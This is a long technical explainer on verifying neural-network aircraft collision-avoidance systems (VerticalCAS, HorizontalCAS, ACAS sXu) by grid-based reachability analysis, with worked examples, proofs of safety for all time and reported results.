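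The number of successor cells also depends heavily on the advisory. Under COC, the aircraft's possible climb rates span seven segments because the pilot may accelerate either up or down. If the same cell's advisory is a descent and the pilot accelerates at exactly −12.2 ft/s², the region spans 210.1 to 221.1 ft and −17.2 to −16.2 ft/s, which touches four of the 10 ft cells.

Rounding outwards also adds an error each second. The example began with a 10 ft range of altitudes. One second later, the region spans 14 ft, but the successor cells, each 10 ft tall, together span 20 ft, from 200 to 220 ft. In the next second, the analysis starts from all of those cells, including the parts that the aircraft cannot reach.

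One alternative is to carry the shape forward. JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, a benchmark for an open-source reachability package, uses the same equations of motion for a level intruder. It represents the possible states as a *zonotope*, which in two dimensions is a polygon whose opposite sides are equal and parallel, and applies the equations to the whole polygon at once. This step is exact when the acceleration is fixed. But the benchmark follows only small starting sets, each 4 ft high with a single climb rate, for ten seconds. Covering every encounter this way would require tracking a growing collection of overlapping polygons. The grid has a fixed number of cells, and each can be recorded as reached or not.

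### HorizontalCAS and the move to Cartesian inputs

The HorizontalCAS score table gives the intruder's position in polar coordinates, as its distance ρ and its bearing θ from the ownship's nose. These coordinates suit collision avoidance, which depends on distance and bearing, but they make it awkward to compute motion along lines and arcs. The update therefore converts the position to Cartesian coordinates, moves both aircraft and converts back.

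If the analysis encloses the result in a box at each conversion between polar and Cartesian coordinates, the region grows even before either aircraft moves. For example, a polar cell might cover distances from 5,000 to 5,100 ft and bearings from 44 to 46 degrees. The smallest Cartesian box around it runs from about 3,473 to 3,669 ft in each coordinate. Converted back, that box covers distances from 4,912 to 5,188 ft and bearings from 43.4 to 46.6 degrees. The range of distances has grown from 100 ft to 276 ft, and the range of bearings has grown by more than half.

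Julian and Kochenderfer found that bounds computed in polar coordinates were too loose, so they retrained the networks with Cartesian inputs, where $x = \rho\cos\theta$ is the distance ahead of the ownship and $y = \rho\sin\theta$ is the distance to its left. They changed only the coordinates in the training data, not the decision process or the score table. The safety proof therefore applies to the retrained networks. It does not cover networks with polar inputs, including the prototype ACAS Xu networks, which take distance and bearing.

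Cartesian inputs $x$ and $y$ also avoid a jump in the bearing, which switches from −180 to 180 degrees when an intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, although the intruder's position barely changes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, suspect that such a jump caused one of the collisions they found.

Retraining, however, was convenient rather than necessary. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, track the motion in Cartesian coordinates and convert each box to polar form only to determine which advisories the original networks could give. The conversion still makes the box looser, which may add advisories the network would not actually give. But they then discard the polar box, so its error never enters the aircraft's positions. The same approach would presumably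 work with a fixed grid of cells.

### Bounding a turn

The ownship starts each second at the origin, pointing along the $x$ axis. Let $v_o$ and $v_i$ be the speeds of the ownship and the intruder, $u_o$ and $u_i$ their turn rates in radians per second (positive to the left), and $\psi$ the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's. An aircraft that turns at a constant rate flies along an arc, and integrating its velocity over one second gives its new position. For the ownship this is

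$$\left( v_o \frac{\sin u_o}{u_o},\;\; v_o \frac{1 - \cos u_o}{u_o} \right)$$

Julian and Kochenderfer separate the straight-line part of each movement from the effect of turning. They define two *error functions*, both of which are zero for an aircraft that flies straight:

$$e_1(u) = \frac{u - \sin u}{u}, \qquad e_2(u) = \frac{1 - \cos u}{u}$$

Here $e_1$ is the fraction of a second's flight that an aircraft loses in the forward direction by turning, and $e_2$ is the fraction by which it moves sideways. Before any change of axes, the intruder's new relative position is

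$$x' = x + v_i\cos\psi - v_o + v_o\,e_1(u_o) - v_i\sin\psi\; e_2(u_i) - v_i\cos\psi\; e_1(u_i)$$

$$y' = y + v_i\sin\psi - v_o\,e_2(u_o) + v_i\cos\psi\; e_2(u_i) - v_i\sin\psi\; e_1(u_i)$$

(Their paper prints a minus sign before $v_o\,e_1(u_o)$, which conflicts with its own formula for the ownship's position. Even if the code contains the same slip, it shifts the result by at most a quarter of a foot per second at a turn rate of 3.5 degrees per second.)

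Both functions are easy to bound for the small turn rates involved. The sideways fraction $e_2$ increases steadily with the turn rate, so its extremes lie at the ends of the range. The forward loss $e_1$ is the same for left and right turns and grows as the turn gets sharper. It is largest at the sharper end of the range, and its minimum is zero if the range includes straight flight. For an ownship turning at 3.5 degrees per second, $e_2$ is about 0.031 and $e_1$ about 0.0006. At 200 ft/s, the ownship moves 6.1 ft sideways and loses 0.12 ft of forward progress in one second.

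The analysis then bounds each term of $x'$ and $y'$ separately and adds the bounds. The results are safe but wider than necessary, like plain interval bounds on a network's scores, because several terms depend on the same heading and turn rate. One-degree heading segments keep the excess width small, because the intruder's straight-line terms vary by at most about 3.2 ft across one degree.

The last step is to rotate the result. The network always sees the intruder from a frame that points along the ownship's nose, so after the ownship has turned by $u_o$ the analysis must turn the intruder's position the other way:

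$$x'' = x'\cos u_o + y'\sin u_o, \qquad y'' = y'\cos u_o - x'\sin u_o, \qquad \psi' = \psi + u_i - u_o$$

At long range, turning the ownship's frame changes the intruder's coordinates far more than the ownship's movement does. A turn of 3.5 degrees shifts an intruder 10,000 ft ahead by 610 ft across the frame.

A rotated box no longer lines up with the axes, so the analysis encloses it in a larger one that does. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), a study of reachable sets for differential equations, shows that when a square rotates by θ, the enclosing box is wider than the square by a factor of $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$. At 3.5 degrees, this factor is 1.059. A program that enclosed the set in a new box every second would make it about three times too wide after 20 seconds of turning, even though rotation doesn't change the set's size. Researchers call this growth the *wrapping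 effect*.

The grid limits the error at the edge of the reachable set because the analysis boxes each cell separately at every step. The error then depends on the size of a cell rather than the size of the whole set, though it still adds up from one second to the next. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) recommends this approach of splitting an uncertain region into small parts and bounding each one separately.

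An uncertain turn rate makes the rotation uncertain too. If the ownship's turn rate can vary by 0.2 degrees per second either way, an intruder 10,000 ft ahead could appear anywhere along a 70 ft stretch across the frame. The intruder's position and relative heading shift together, since both follow from the same turn, but the box allows any position with any heading. It therefore contains encounters that no single turn rate could produce.

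Bak and Tran avoid the boxes by treating the forward and sideways velocities of each aircraft as state variables. If the turn rate is constant and known, this makes the equations of motion linear, so a polygon-like set in eight dimensions can be propagated exactly. This method requires each advisory to correspond to a single exact turn rate, while the looser bounds with $e_1$ and $e_2$ also work for a range of turn rates.

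### Why the proof assumes gentler flying

Both systems already have limits on acceleration and turn rate, which their decision processes used to compute the score tables. The safety analysis starts from much tighter ones:

| | Decision process | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **VerticalCAS (ft/s²)** | | |
| COC | −10.7 to 10.7 | −3 to 3 |
| Climb of at least 1,500 ft/min | 8.33 to 16.2 | 12.2 |
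| Strengthened climb | 10.7 to 16.2 | 13.4 |
| Intruder | −4.0 to 4.0 | Level flight |
| **HorizontalCAS (degrees per second)** | | |
| COC | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 |
| Weak turn | 1 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Strong turn | 2 to 4 | 3.5 |
| Intruder | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The decision process can use wide acceleration limits because it weights each outcome by its probability. Under COC, it gives the ownship a one-in-four chance of accelerating upwards at the maximum rate in any second. The chance of ten such seconds in a row is about one in a million, so that path has almost no effect on the score. A reachability analysis treats all possible paths equally, so the proof fails if this one leads to an NMAC. Ten seconds at 10.7 ft/s² would move the ownship 535 ft from its expected altitude, compared with 150 ft at 3 ft/s².

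A formal check also needs firm limits on the pilot's acceleration. If the model used a bell curve instead, no acceleration would be impossible, and the analysis would have to count every state as reachable.

Julian and Kochenderfer use the toy car in the valley to show the difference between likely and possible disturbances. They added a disturbance to the engine's push and ran 10,000 simulations from random starting points. Random disturbances averaged out and did not change the longest time the car took to reach the goal. When the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car reached the goal only if the disturbance stayed below half the engine's full push. The reachability method could prove that the car would reach the goal only for disturbances up to a quarter of full push. This gap comes at least partly from over-approximation, and smaller cells might narrow it.

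For the aircraft, Julian and Kochenderfer treat the tight limits as a starting point and widen them by an amount δ until the proof fails. (For VerticalCAS, the largest δ that still gives a proof takes every advisory except COC beyond the decision process's range.)

The paper's turn-rate limits for HorizontalCAS contradict its list of advisories. That list gives left turns positive rates and right turns negative ones, whether weak or strong. The limits for the safety analysis reverse the signs for strong turns, with 3.5 degrees per second for strong right and −3.5 for strong left. If the code did the same, the simulated ownship would turn left whenever the network advised a strong right turn, and a successful proof would be very surprising. A misprint is more likely, and anyone can check the published code.

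### Between one second and the next

The successor region describes the aircraft exactly one second later. The analysis tests for an NMAC only at those instants, so in principle two aircraft could pass too close and separate again between tests. Clavière and colleagues call the method "not totally sound" for this reason. For each second, their own method computes a tight box for the final instant, from which the next second starts, and a larger box that contains every state during that second. They test the larger box for collisions. A single box around a whole second of flight would be very loose, so they divide the second into ten parts and enclose each part separately.

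The omission does not overturn the published result for HorizontalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer prove that the system keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally under the limits in the table above. The aircraft fly at 200 and 185 ft/s, so they can close at no more than 385 ft/s, whichever way they turn. Every instant is within half a second of a test, and the gap can shrink by at most 193 ft in that time. At least 853 ft therefore remains, well outside the 500 ft limit. Even if the aircraft lost vertical separation partway through a second, and the proof covered only the test at the end of it, at least 661 ft would remain.

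At the widest acceleration limits for which Julian and Kochenderfer report a proof, VerticalCAS has no such margin. Its guaranteed vertical separation when τ reaches 0 is 101 ft, one foot more than the NMAC limit. The ownship can climb at up to 2,500 ft/min, or about 42 ft/s, so the argument from closing speed would leave only about 80 ft.

That estimate is too pessimistic, because an ownship that closes in and is still 101 ft away at the next test must have reversed its vertical motion in between. Crossing to the intruder's other side would take a rate of more than 200 ft/s, which is impossible here. With an acceleration of at most 18.4 ft/s², the separation between two tests can fall below the smaller of the two tested values by at most 2.3 ft (one eighth of 18.4). That could still leave only 98.7 ft, which is an NMAC. With the tight limits in the table, the guaranteed separation is 390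 ft, so the dip cannot cause an NMAC.

Bak and Tran, who also test only once a second, note that standard methods can extend such an analysis to continuous time by enlarging the initial set before following it from second to second. For VerticalCAS, requiring 103 ft at each test instead of 100 ft would be enough. The run that guarantees 101 ft would then no longer count as a proof, although smaller cells might raise its guarantee to 103 ft.

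## Computing the reachable set and proving safety for all time

Each cell now has an advisory set, and each advisory in the set has a list of successor cells. The next step is to follow those lists one second at a time from every way an encounter can begin. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous* (2014) compares this kind of computation to exhaustive simulation in breadth-first order. Instead of finishing one encounter before starting the next, as a simulator does, reachability analysis moves all encounters forward together by one second, records where they could be, and repeats.

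At step $t$, the *reachable set* $\mathcal{R}_t$ contains every cell that an encounter could occupy $t$ seconds after the start. The analysis marks each cell once, however many encounters pass through it, and does not record how they got there. All encounters in the set have the same τ, so the analysis marks at most 147,060 cells per step for VerticalCAS, counting each previous advisory separately. For HorizontalCAS, the number is about 370 million.

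*Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the general problem, which starts from a model, a set of initial states and an unsafe set. An ideal analyser returns either a proof that no run leads from an initial state to an unsafe one, or an example of a run that does. No program can do this for every system. Schilling and Zimmermann note that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently complex *plants* (the physical systems under control), even without a controller. The grid avoids this obstacle by using a finite number of cells, which makes each step a finite computation. The tradeoff is that the method can only prove safety or fail to prove it, since any path it finds to an NMAC may be spurious.

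### The algorithm

Julian and Kochenderfer print the algorithm as a short piece of pseudocode. With one correction, and with the cells at the edge of the sensing region written in, it amounts to this:

```
reachable ← all cells with maximum τ
repeat
    if reachable contains an NMAC cell
        return "not proved"
    next ← edge cells, with τ one second lower (or 0)
    for each cell c in reachable
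        for each advisory a in the advisory set of c
            for each cell c′ that the successor region of c and a touches
                add c′ to next
    if next = reachable
        return "safe for all time"
    reachable ← next
```

An NMAC cell is one with τ = 0 that overlaps the NMAC limits. An intruder at the ownship's altitude with τ = 20 isn't in such a cell, because the aircraft won't lose horizontal separation for another 20 seconds. Since every cell includes a value of τ, the two sets can be equal only when τ has reached 0.

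The correction is to the line that adds cells, which as printed adds the old cell $c$ to the new set instead of the successor cell $c'$. A program that followed it literally could never mark a cell outside the starting set, so it would return "Safe" for any system whose starting cells are safe. It would also never get below the maximum τ, but the paper plots reachable sets down to τ = 0, so this must be a misprint and not an error in the code. Julian and Kochenderfer have the line right in their other 2019 paper, the one with the toy car. Irfan, Julian and colleagues also print it correctly in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, where they apply the method to networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS sXu.

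The printed version returns "Unsafe" when it finds an NMAC cell, which overstates the result. Irfan and colleagues first ran their analysis on a grid of 6.86 million cells and could not rule out an NMAC. When they divided the horizontal positions more finely, for a total of 34.6 million cells, the same networks passed under the same assumptions about flight, so the first failure came from the grid.

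(The printed version also compares each successor region with every cell in the grid. With 370 million cells, that would take around 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons per step. A usable program instead works out from the region's limits which cells it overlaps.)

### Where encounters begin

The starting set contains every cell with the maximum τ, so it includes every position and vertical rate on the grid. In VerticalCAS, the intruder may start at the same altitude as the ownship, and in HorizontalCAS it may start directly overhead. No starting cell is an NMAC cell, since τ is still above 0.

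In their first study of VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer started only from cells whose previous advisory was COC, which fits a system that has not yet alerted. A larger starting set makes the proof harder but covers more situations, such as an ownship still climbing because of an earlier intruder.

Some encounters never pass through the starting set. Suppose the intruder is 4,000 ft above the ownship, outside the 3,000 ft that the grid covers, and the ownship climbs towards it. By the time the intruder comes within 3,000 ft, τ may already be 15. An analysis that followed only the starting cells would miss this encounter. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore add the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range to the reachable set at every step. For HorizontalCAS, they add the cells on the boundary of the sensing region, which represent an intruder close in altitude but still far off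 horizontally.

The same edge cells also cover encounters that leave the grid. If a successor region extends above the altitude range, the analysis has no cell to mark there, but the intruder can only return through the edge. The edge cells should include every possible previous advisory, because an intruder may leave while an advisory is in force and return a second later. But the grid has no cells for vertical rates beyond its limits, such as an ownship climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and no edge cells for the ownship's return to a lower rate, so the proof applies only while the ownship's vertical rate stays within 2,500 ft/min.

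The edge must also be thick enough that an intruder cannot cross it between two advisories. In HorizontalCAS the aircraft can close at up to 385 ft/s. If the outermost cells were 100 ft deep, an intruder could be just outside the grid at one advisory and past those cells at the next, so it would first appear in a cell the analysis had never marked. A layer at least 385 ft deep prevents this, and for VerticalCAS 42 ft is enough. Both grids have larger cells far from the ownship, so they may well meet this condition without special treatment.

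### An example with five cells

A toy problem has five cells in a row, numbered by distance from the ownship. Cell 0 is an NMAC, and cell 4 is the sensing edge, where new intruders can arrive at any time. τ is already 0, and for simplicity the previous advisory has no effect.

| Cell | Possible cells one second later |
|---|---|
| 4 (sensing edge) | 4, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 2 |
| 0 (NMAC) | irrelevant |

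The analysis starts with {4}. After one second the intruder could be in cell 4 or 3, so the reachable set is {4, 3}. After two seconds it is {4, 3, 2}, because cell 3 can lead to cell 2. In the next step, cell 4 leads to 4 and 3, cell 3 leads to 3 and 2, cell 2 leads back to 3, and new arrivals add cell 4, so the set is {4, 3, 2} again. It has stopped changing and contains no NMAC cell, so the algorithm returns "safe for all time".

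The set of cells the intruder could be in stops changing, even though the intruder itself could alternate between cells 3 and 2 for the rest of the flight.

From cell 1, the intruder can reach the NMAC in one second, perhaps because the network gives a bad advisory there or because no advisory would help. But none of the cells 4, 3 and 2 leads to cell 1, so the system is safe even though the network may be wrong in one of its five cells. Julian (2020), in the thesis *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, notes more generally that an unsafe action in some state does not make the whole system unsafe if earlier actions keep the system out of that state. A test of the network alone would have to reject this network, because such a test can't show that the intruder never enters cell 1. The result depends on where encounters begin. If an intruder could first appear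 in cell 1, an NMAC might follow a second later.

Cell 3 is among its own successors. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that once such a cell enters a reachable set, it stays in every later one. This was a serious problem for their toy car, because they wanted to prove that the car always reaches the goal, and they could not rule out that it stays forever in a cell that leads to itself. They split every such cell until no cell was its own successor. Collision avoidance requires this splitting only for dangerous cells, and cell 3 is not one of them, so an intruder may stay there indefinitely without harm.

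### Safety up to a given second

The five cells are few enough to check by eye. For the real grids, the guarantee depends on a proof by induction that at every step $t$, if the intruder is inside the grid, the true state lies in some cell of $\mathcal{R}_t$.

Steps are numbered in seconds from the start of the countdown. In VerticalCAS, step 0 is τ = 40 and step 25 is τ = 15, so an intruder that first appears at τ = 15 joins the computation at step 25. One that first appears at τ = 0 can join at step 40 or any later step.

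The claim is true at step 0 because $\mathcal{R}_0$ contains every cell with the maximum τ. Now suppose it is true at step $t$, and consider an encounter one second later. There are two cases.

- If the intruder was already inside the grid at step $t$, the true state was in some cell $c$ of $\mathcal{R}_t$. The advisory $a$ that the network gave there is in the cell's advisory set, and the state one second later is in the successor region of $c$ and $a$, both by definition. The cell around the new state touches that region, so the algorithm added it to $\mathcal{R}_{t+1}$.
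- If the intruder has only just come inside the grid, it is in an edge cell, and the algorithm added all of those.

In both cases the claim holds at step $t+1$, so by induction it holds at every step. If none of the sets $\mathcal{R}_0, \dots, \mathcal{R}_t$ contains an NMAC cell, then no real encounter has an NMAC at any of the once-a-second tests up to step $t$.

### Safety after τ reaches 0

Julian and Kochenderfer ended their first analysis of VerticalCAS at τ = 0. If the aircraft meet head-on, little can go wrong after that, because at the HorizontalCAS closing speed of 385 ft/s the intruder crosses the full 1,000 ft width of the NMAC cylinder in less than three seconds. But if both fly in the same direction and the ownship gains only 15 ft/s on the intruder, the same 1,000 ft takes more than a minute. At equal speeds, the intruder never leaves the cylinder. VerticalCAS can't distinguish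 these cases because τ is 0 in all of them, so it may have to keep the aircraft apart vertically for the rest of the flight. The corresponding case for HorizontalCAS is ordinary, since two aircraft cruising at the same altitude have no vertical separation for as long as both stay there.

Checking more steps would extend the guarantee by a few more seconds each time without ever completing it. The way out is that the step rule stops changing once τ reaches 0. Write $F(X)$ for the set that the algorithm computes from a set $X$ of cells with τ = 0, including the edge cells. From then on,

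$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = F(\mathcal{R}_t)$$

with the same $F$ at every step. Suppose that at some step $n$ the next set equals the present one, so that $\mathcal{R}_{n+1} = \mathcal{R}_n$. The set after that is

$$\mathcal{R}_{n+2} = F(\mathcal{R}_{n+1}) = F(\mathcal{R}_n) = \mathcal{R}_{n+1} = \mathcal{R}_n$$

and repeating the argument gives the same set at every later step. If $\mathcal{R}_n$ contains no NMAC cell, no later set does. By the earlier induction, every real encounter stays inside these sets, so no NMAC can occur at any later test, however long the aircraft fly together. This is a second induction, and the computer only has to check its one concrete fact, that two successive sets are equal.

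The argument would fail during the countdown, even if two successive sets happened to contain the same positions. HorizontalCAS uses one group of networks while τ falls from 39 to 30 and another from 29 to 20. A set that stopped changing at τ = 33 could start changing again at τ = 29, when different networks take over. In VerticalCAS, τ is an input to every network's decisions through the cells, so the advisory sets can change every second. (A set can also fail to settle after τ = 0, in which case the argument doesn't apply as it stands.)

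### Inclusion is enough

Equality is more than the proof needs. Suppose only that every cell of the next set already belongs to the present one, so that $\mathcal{R}_{n+1} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_n$. The step rule treats each cell separately and pools the results, so a smaller set of cells can never produce additional successors. In symbols, if $X \subseteq Y$, then $F(X) \subseteq F(Y)$. Therefore

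$$\mathcal{R}_{n+2} = F(\mathcal{R}_{n+1}) \subseteq F(\mathcal{R}_n) = \mathcal{R}_{n+1} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_n$$

and every later set stays inside $\mathcal{R}_n$ as well. The sets may go on shrinking for a long time, but no new cell can enter.

The toy problem shows the difference if we add a cell 5 that leads only to cell 4 and that no other cell leads to. If the encounter may begin in any of the cells 5, 4, 3 and 2, the next set is {4, 3, 2}. This set is contained in the starting set but not equal to it, so an algorithm that tests for inclusion can stop here, while one that tests for equality has to compute another step.

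An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. If $F(S) \subseteq S$, the states covered by the cells in $S$ form an invariant set, because any state in those cells leads to a state in them a second later. The settled reachable set is an example, as is {4, 3, 2} in the toy problem. The set {4, 3} is not invariant, because cell 3 can lead to cell 2. It contains no NMAC cell, but that alone doesn't prove safety, because an encounter can leave the set and its safety then depends on what lies outside.

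Suppose an invariant set $S$, meaning one that satisfies $F(S) \subseteq S$, contains every cell in the reachable set at τ = 0 and no NMAC cell. Then no encounter has an NMAC at a later test, whether $S$ came from a forward search, a different program or a guess. For simple avoidance rules, people can derive invariants by hand. Checking that $F(S) \subseteq S$ takes a single pass through the cells of $S$.

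The safety guarantee can also resume after a brief breach of the assumptions, because it depends only on the present state. If a pilot accelerates harder than the limits allow for one second, the proof no longer determines where the aircraft will be, but the guarantee holds again if the state afterwards still lies in the invariant set $S$. An ownship on the boundary of $S$ has no room for such a breach, while one 2,500 ft above the intruder has plenty.

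### The premises

The proof depends on five conditions, and the computation itself cannot reveal whether they hold.

The proof for all time requires the step rule to stay fixed after τ reaches 0, so neither the network's weights nor the aircraft's performance can change during the encounter. An ownship near its maximum altitude, for example, may no longer be able to climb as fast as the analysis assumes. If the rule changes from second to second, the step-by-step induction still works as long as each step uses the correct rule. But the conclusion about all later time no longer follows, because a set that one rule leaves unchanged may grow under another.

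Each cell has to record the previous advisory, because that determines which network makes the next decision. Suppose the two aircraft are at the same altitude, and the network continues a climb after a climb advisory and a descent after a descent advisory. A cell that didn't record the previous advisory would need both in its advisory set. The analysis would then include a path in which the ownship alternates between the two advisories every second and stays level with the intruder until τ runs out. The proof would fail because of this path, even though the real system never takes it. Leaving out one of the two advisories would be worse, since the analysis could then miss a path that the system does take. Each cell also has to record anything else that affects the next second, such as an older advisory that a slow pilot is still following.

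New intruders may appear only at the edge of the grid, except at the start of the countdown, when they may appear anywhere. An intruder whose transponder starts working when it is already nearby violates this condition. In the toy problem, it could appear in cell 1, which is outside the settled set {4, 3, 2}, so the safety proof would not cover it.

The advisory sets have to contain every advisory the network can give. Suppose one advisory in cell 3 of the toy problem leads to cell 1, and the verification tool wrongly rules it out. The computation still settles at {4, 3, 2} and returns "safe for all time", with no sign of the mistake, even though a real intruder can go from 4 to 3 to 1 to 0.

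The successor regions must contain every state that the aircraft can reach in one second. This condition fails if a pilot exceeds the assumed acceleration or if τ does not count down one second at a time. Suppose an intruder flying at the ownship's altitude with τ = 30 turns towards it, so that τ drops immediately to 10. A position level with the intruder may well be in the reachable set at τ = 30, but the analysis may have excluded it at τ = 10 because the ownship would have moved away during the 20 seconds that this encounter skips. A sudden increase to the maximum τ is harmless because the starting set contains every cell with that τ.

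### Results with the nominal limits

Julian and Kochenderfer first ran both analyses with the nominal limits on acceleration and turn rate, without widening them (δ = 0). Both reachable sets converged without including an NMAC.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown starts at | τ = 40 s | τ = 80 s |
| Time to settle after τ = 0 | 29 s | 115 s |
| Guaranteed separation | 390 ft vertically at τ = 0; 530 ft once settled | 1,046 ft horizontally |
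| NMAC limit in that dimension | 100 ft | 500 ft |

The VerticalCAS run took 69 one-second steps, and the HorizontalCAS run took 195. In both, the reachable set initially covers the whole grid. As τ counts down, a gap opens around the intruder's altitude in VerticalCAS and around the ownship's position in HorizontalCAS. By τ = 0, the gap contains the entire NMAC region, and it never closes.

In VerticalCAS, the gap continues to widen after τ = 0. The encounters that are only 390 ft apart at that moment presumably began near the intruder's altitude and had just 40 seconds to move away. Intruders that arrive later must first cross almost 3,000 ft of altitude while τ stays at 0, so the network can react much earlier. Once the first group has moved on, no encounter comes closer than 530 ft. The paper doesn't give the separation for the seconds in between, but none of the reachable sets for those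 seconds can contain an NMAC cell, because the run would have stopped on reaching one.

If the VerticalCAS sets only shrank during those 29 seconds, an inclusion test would have ended the run one step beyond τ = 0. The guarantee would then have been 390 ft for all later time, still almost four times the NMAC limit. Continuing until the sets are equal takes more computation but gives a better guarantee of 530 ft.

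Julian and Kochenderfer also tried to find out how late HorizontalCAS can begin to act. With several intruders around, the ownship may have to let one of them come closer while it avoids another. They removed a circle of positions from the starting set, so that the encounter begins only when the intruder is outside it:

$$(x - v_o t)^2 + y^2 > (v_o t + d)^2$$

Here $v_o$ is the ownship's speed of 200 ft/s and $d$ is 2,000 ft. The circle is drawn so that an ownship flying straight from the start stays at least $d$ feet from the intruder for $t$ seconds, even if the intruder flies straight at it. The analysis found a path to an NMAC with $t = 20$ and proved safety with $t = 24$. Directly ahead, the first circle extends to 10,000 ft and the second to 11,600 ft, which give 26 and 30 seconds of warning of an intruder approaching head-on at 385 ft/s. The failure at $t = 20$ may be spurious, so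 the true limit could be closer in. Julian and Kochenderfer conclude that a proof doesn't need to analyse the whole state space in equal detail, since the decisions that matter for safety lie in a small part of it.

### Wrong advisories in a safe system

The ACAS sXu prototype provides a large-scale counterpart to cell 1. Irfan and colleagues trained 50 networks that occupy 792 KB, against about 2 GB for the table, and examined 45 of them for *local robustness*. The other five correspond to a τ at which the table always advises COC. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same best advisory into boxes and measured how much of each box's volume gets that advisory from the network. If the network advises something else in part of a box, it disagrees with the table at a point where the surrounding entries all give the same advisory.

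Irfan and colleagues tested 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total. The median network gave the expected advisory in 99.66% of the volume, and the worst network in 67.03%. By this measure, all 45 networks gave a wrong advisory somewhere. The reachability analysis nevertheless proved that no NMAC cell is reachable under the nominal turn rates, with at least 1,000 ft of horizontal separation when τ reaches 0.

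These two findings are compatible if the wrong advisories occur in states that no encounter reaches, or if they do little harm, such as an unnecessary turn when the intruder is far away. Some of the wrong advisories may also be dangerous at speeds that the proof doesn't cover. The reachability analysis used a single pair of speeds, 186 and 142 ft/s, while the robustness tests covered ownship speeds from 100 to 472 ft/s and intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft/s.

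The same analysis works for the original table, with a lookup of its nearest entries replacing the network queries. For the table, Irfan and colleagues could guarantee a separation of only 781 ft at τ = 0, and they suggest that replacing it with networks does not degrade safety. The figures don't quite establish this, because each is a lower limit on the real separation, and the over-approximation may have been larger for the table.

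They also ran a version in which both aircraft are at the same altitude from the beginning. As in the toy problem, the starting set contains only the edge cells with τ = 0. After the sets had settled, the guaranteed separation was 2,600 ft for the networks and 2,756 ft for the table. Both are much larger than the figures for the full starting set, where the intruder may begin directly above the ownship and lose vertical separation 100 seconds later. When the intruder has to approach from the edge, the system has the whole approach in which to turn away. The table's guarantee is now slightly larger than the networks', reversing the earlier order, which is another reason not to rank the systems by these guarantees.

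## When the reachable set does not settle

The reachable set settled in both published runs, but the method does not guarantee that it will. Julian and Kochenderfer warn that the set may never become steady, and advise checking it for repeating cycles in that case. They add that without a cycle, there is no inductive argument about all future time. They do not pursue the problem further, since all their collision avoidance experiments converged.

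A run that doesn't settle has three possible outcomes. The sets may repeat in a cycle, which can still give a proof for all time. A set may contain an NMAC cell, in which case the proof fails. Or the analyst may run out of time or memory first, which leaves a guarantee for only the seconds already computed.

### Sets that repeat in a cycle

Suppose τ is 0 and two cells, P and Q, lead only to each other. This could happen if they cover the same positions, the previous advisory is weak left in P and weak right in Q, and the network reverses its advice every second. If the encounter starts in P, the reachable sets alternate between {P} and {Q}. The published algorithm compares each set only with the one before it, so it would run forever on this example.

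A proof is still available. Let $F$ be the step rule that turns one reachable set into the next once τ is 0, and suppose that the set at step $m+p$ equals the set at step $m$. Applying $F$ to both sides $j$ times gives

$$\mathcal{R}_{m+p+j} = F^{\,j}(\mathcal{R}_{m+p}) = F^{\,j}(\mathcal{R}_m) = \mathcal{R}_{m+j}$$

so the same $p$ sets recur indefinitely. If none of them contains an NMAC cell, and no earlier set did, the system is safe for all time. Convergence is the case $p = 1$.

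A grid of $n$ cells has $2^n$ possible sets, and each set determines the next, so the sequence must repeat within $2^n$ steps. For the 147,060 VerticalCAS cells with τ = 0, this bound has more than 44,000 digits. Fortunately, the step rule has additional structure that this bound does not use.

A cell belongs to the next set if at least one of its predecessors belongs to the present one. Jarrah, Laubenbacher and Veliz-Cuba (2008), in *The Dynamics of Conjunctive and Disjunctive Boolean Networks*, study networks of on-off switches that follow this rule, with gene regulation among their applications. The rule also amounts to multiplying by a *Boolean matrix*, a table of zeros and ones that records which cell leads to which. As De Schutter and De Moor (1999) explain in *On the sequence of consecutive powers of a matrix*, the $k$-th power of the matrix has a one wherever a path of exactly $k$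 steps connects two cells. (The edge cells, which the algorithm adds at every step, fit this description if each one counts as its own successor.)

The sets may keep changing for a while before they start to repeat. In one of De Schutter and De Moor's examples, cell 1 leads to cells 2 and 3, cell 2 leads to cell 1, and cell 3 leads to cell 2. Starting from cell 3, the sets are {3}, {2}, {1}, {2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. The set then stops changing, after five steps, which is the limit for three cells. *Boolean Inner product Spaces and Boolean Matrices* (2009) gives the limit for $n$ cells as $(n-1)^2 + 1$ steps. For VerticalCAS the limit is about 22 billion steps, or almost 700 years of flight, but the actual run took 29 steps.

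The cycle that follows can be much longer. Suppose P and Q alternate as before, while three other cells, A, B and C, lead to one another in a ring. Starting from P and A, the sets are

$$\{P,A\},\ \{Q,B\},\ \{P,C\},\ \{Q,A\},\ \{P,B\},\ \{Q,C\}$$

and then {P, A} again. Cycles of length 2 and 3 together have period 6, their least common multiple. Separate rings of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 cells use only 41 cells and have a period of 30,030. According to *Complexity of limit cycles with block-sequential update schedules in conjunctive networks* (2022), the longest possible period for $n$ cells is the largest least common multiple of any whole numbers that add up to $n$. *Nondeterminism makes unary 1-limited automata concise* (2025) quotes a bound on the natural logarithm of that number, $1.05313\sqrt{n \ln n}$. On the VerticalCAS grid it allows a period of up to about $10^{605}$ seconds.

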